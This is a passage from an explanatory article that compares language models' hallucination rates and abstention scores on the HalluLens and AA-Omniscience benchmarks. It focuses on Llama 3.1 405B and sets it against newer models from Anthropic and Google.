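Llama's index varied much more when the prompt included documents. It was 0.70 when a passage supported a false statement, the highest of the five open models. When the documents contradicted each other, it fell to 0.17, the lowest of the five.

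### Expert questions and current models

The 405B model's caution still compared well more than a year after its release. *AA-Omniscience* (Jackson, Keating and colleagues, 2025) tested 36 models on 6,000 questions, most of them hard enough to need an expert, about subjects such as law, health and software engineering. The prompt told each model to answer only if it was confident. The paper's index is the percentage of correct answers minus the percentage of wrong ones, which is the score used above with λ = 1.

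Only three models scored above zero on Artificial Analysis's test in November 2025, led by Claude 4.1 Opus with 4.8. Jackson and colleagues placed Llama 3.1 405B among the models with less knowledge but higher reliability. It scored higher than larger versions of Kimi K2, a newer Chinese model, because it had one of the lowest hallucination rates, at 51% (Artificial Analysis, 2025).

That rate is the share of wrong answers among all responses that were not correct, so it can't be compared with the 26.84% from HalluLens. Calculated the same way, the HalluLens rates are about 17% for Llama 3.1 405B and 91% for GPT-4o. The 405B model was thus much more likely to guess on the expert questions than on the Wikipedia ones, even though the prompt included a warning against guessing.

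Current models answer far more questions correctly. In September 2026, Artificial Analysis (2026) reported that Claude Fable 5.1 attempted 93.4% of the questions and answered 67.2% of the full set correctly. Its hallucination rate was 72.6%, well above Llama 3.1 405B's 51%, but that rate applied only to the 32.8% of questions it failed to answer correctly, so it got about 24% of all questions wrong. Llama must have got at least 31% wrong, since no model in the 2025 test answered more than 39% correctly.

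In October 2026, Artificial Analysis removed questions that had become too easy, so new scores can't be compared with older ones. In the new rankings, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon is first with 54, ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 with 48 and Claude Fable 5.1 with 46. The published scores and rates are enough to work out how two of these models reached their ranks.

| Model | Correct | Wrong | Declined or partly right | Index |
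|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 4 Carbon | About 59% | About 5% | About 37% | 54 |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 68% | About 22% | About 10% | 46 |

Choosing between them is much like choosing between Llama 3.1 70B and Llama 3.3 70B. Claude's additional correct answers outweigh its additional errors only if the penalty for a wrong answer is less than about half the credit for a right one.
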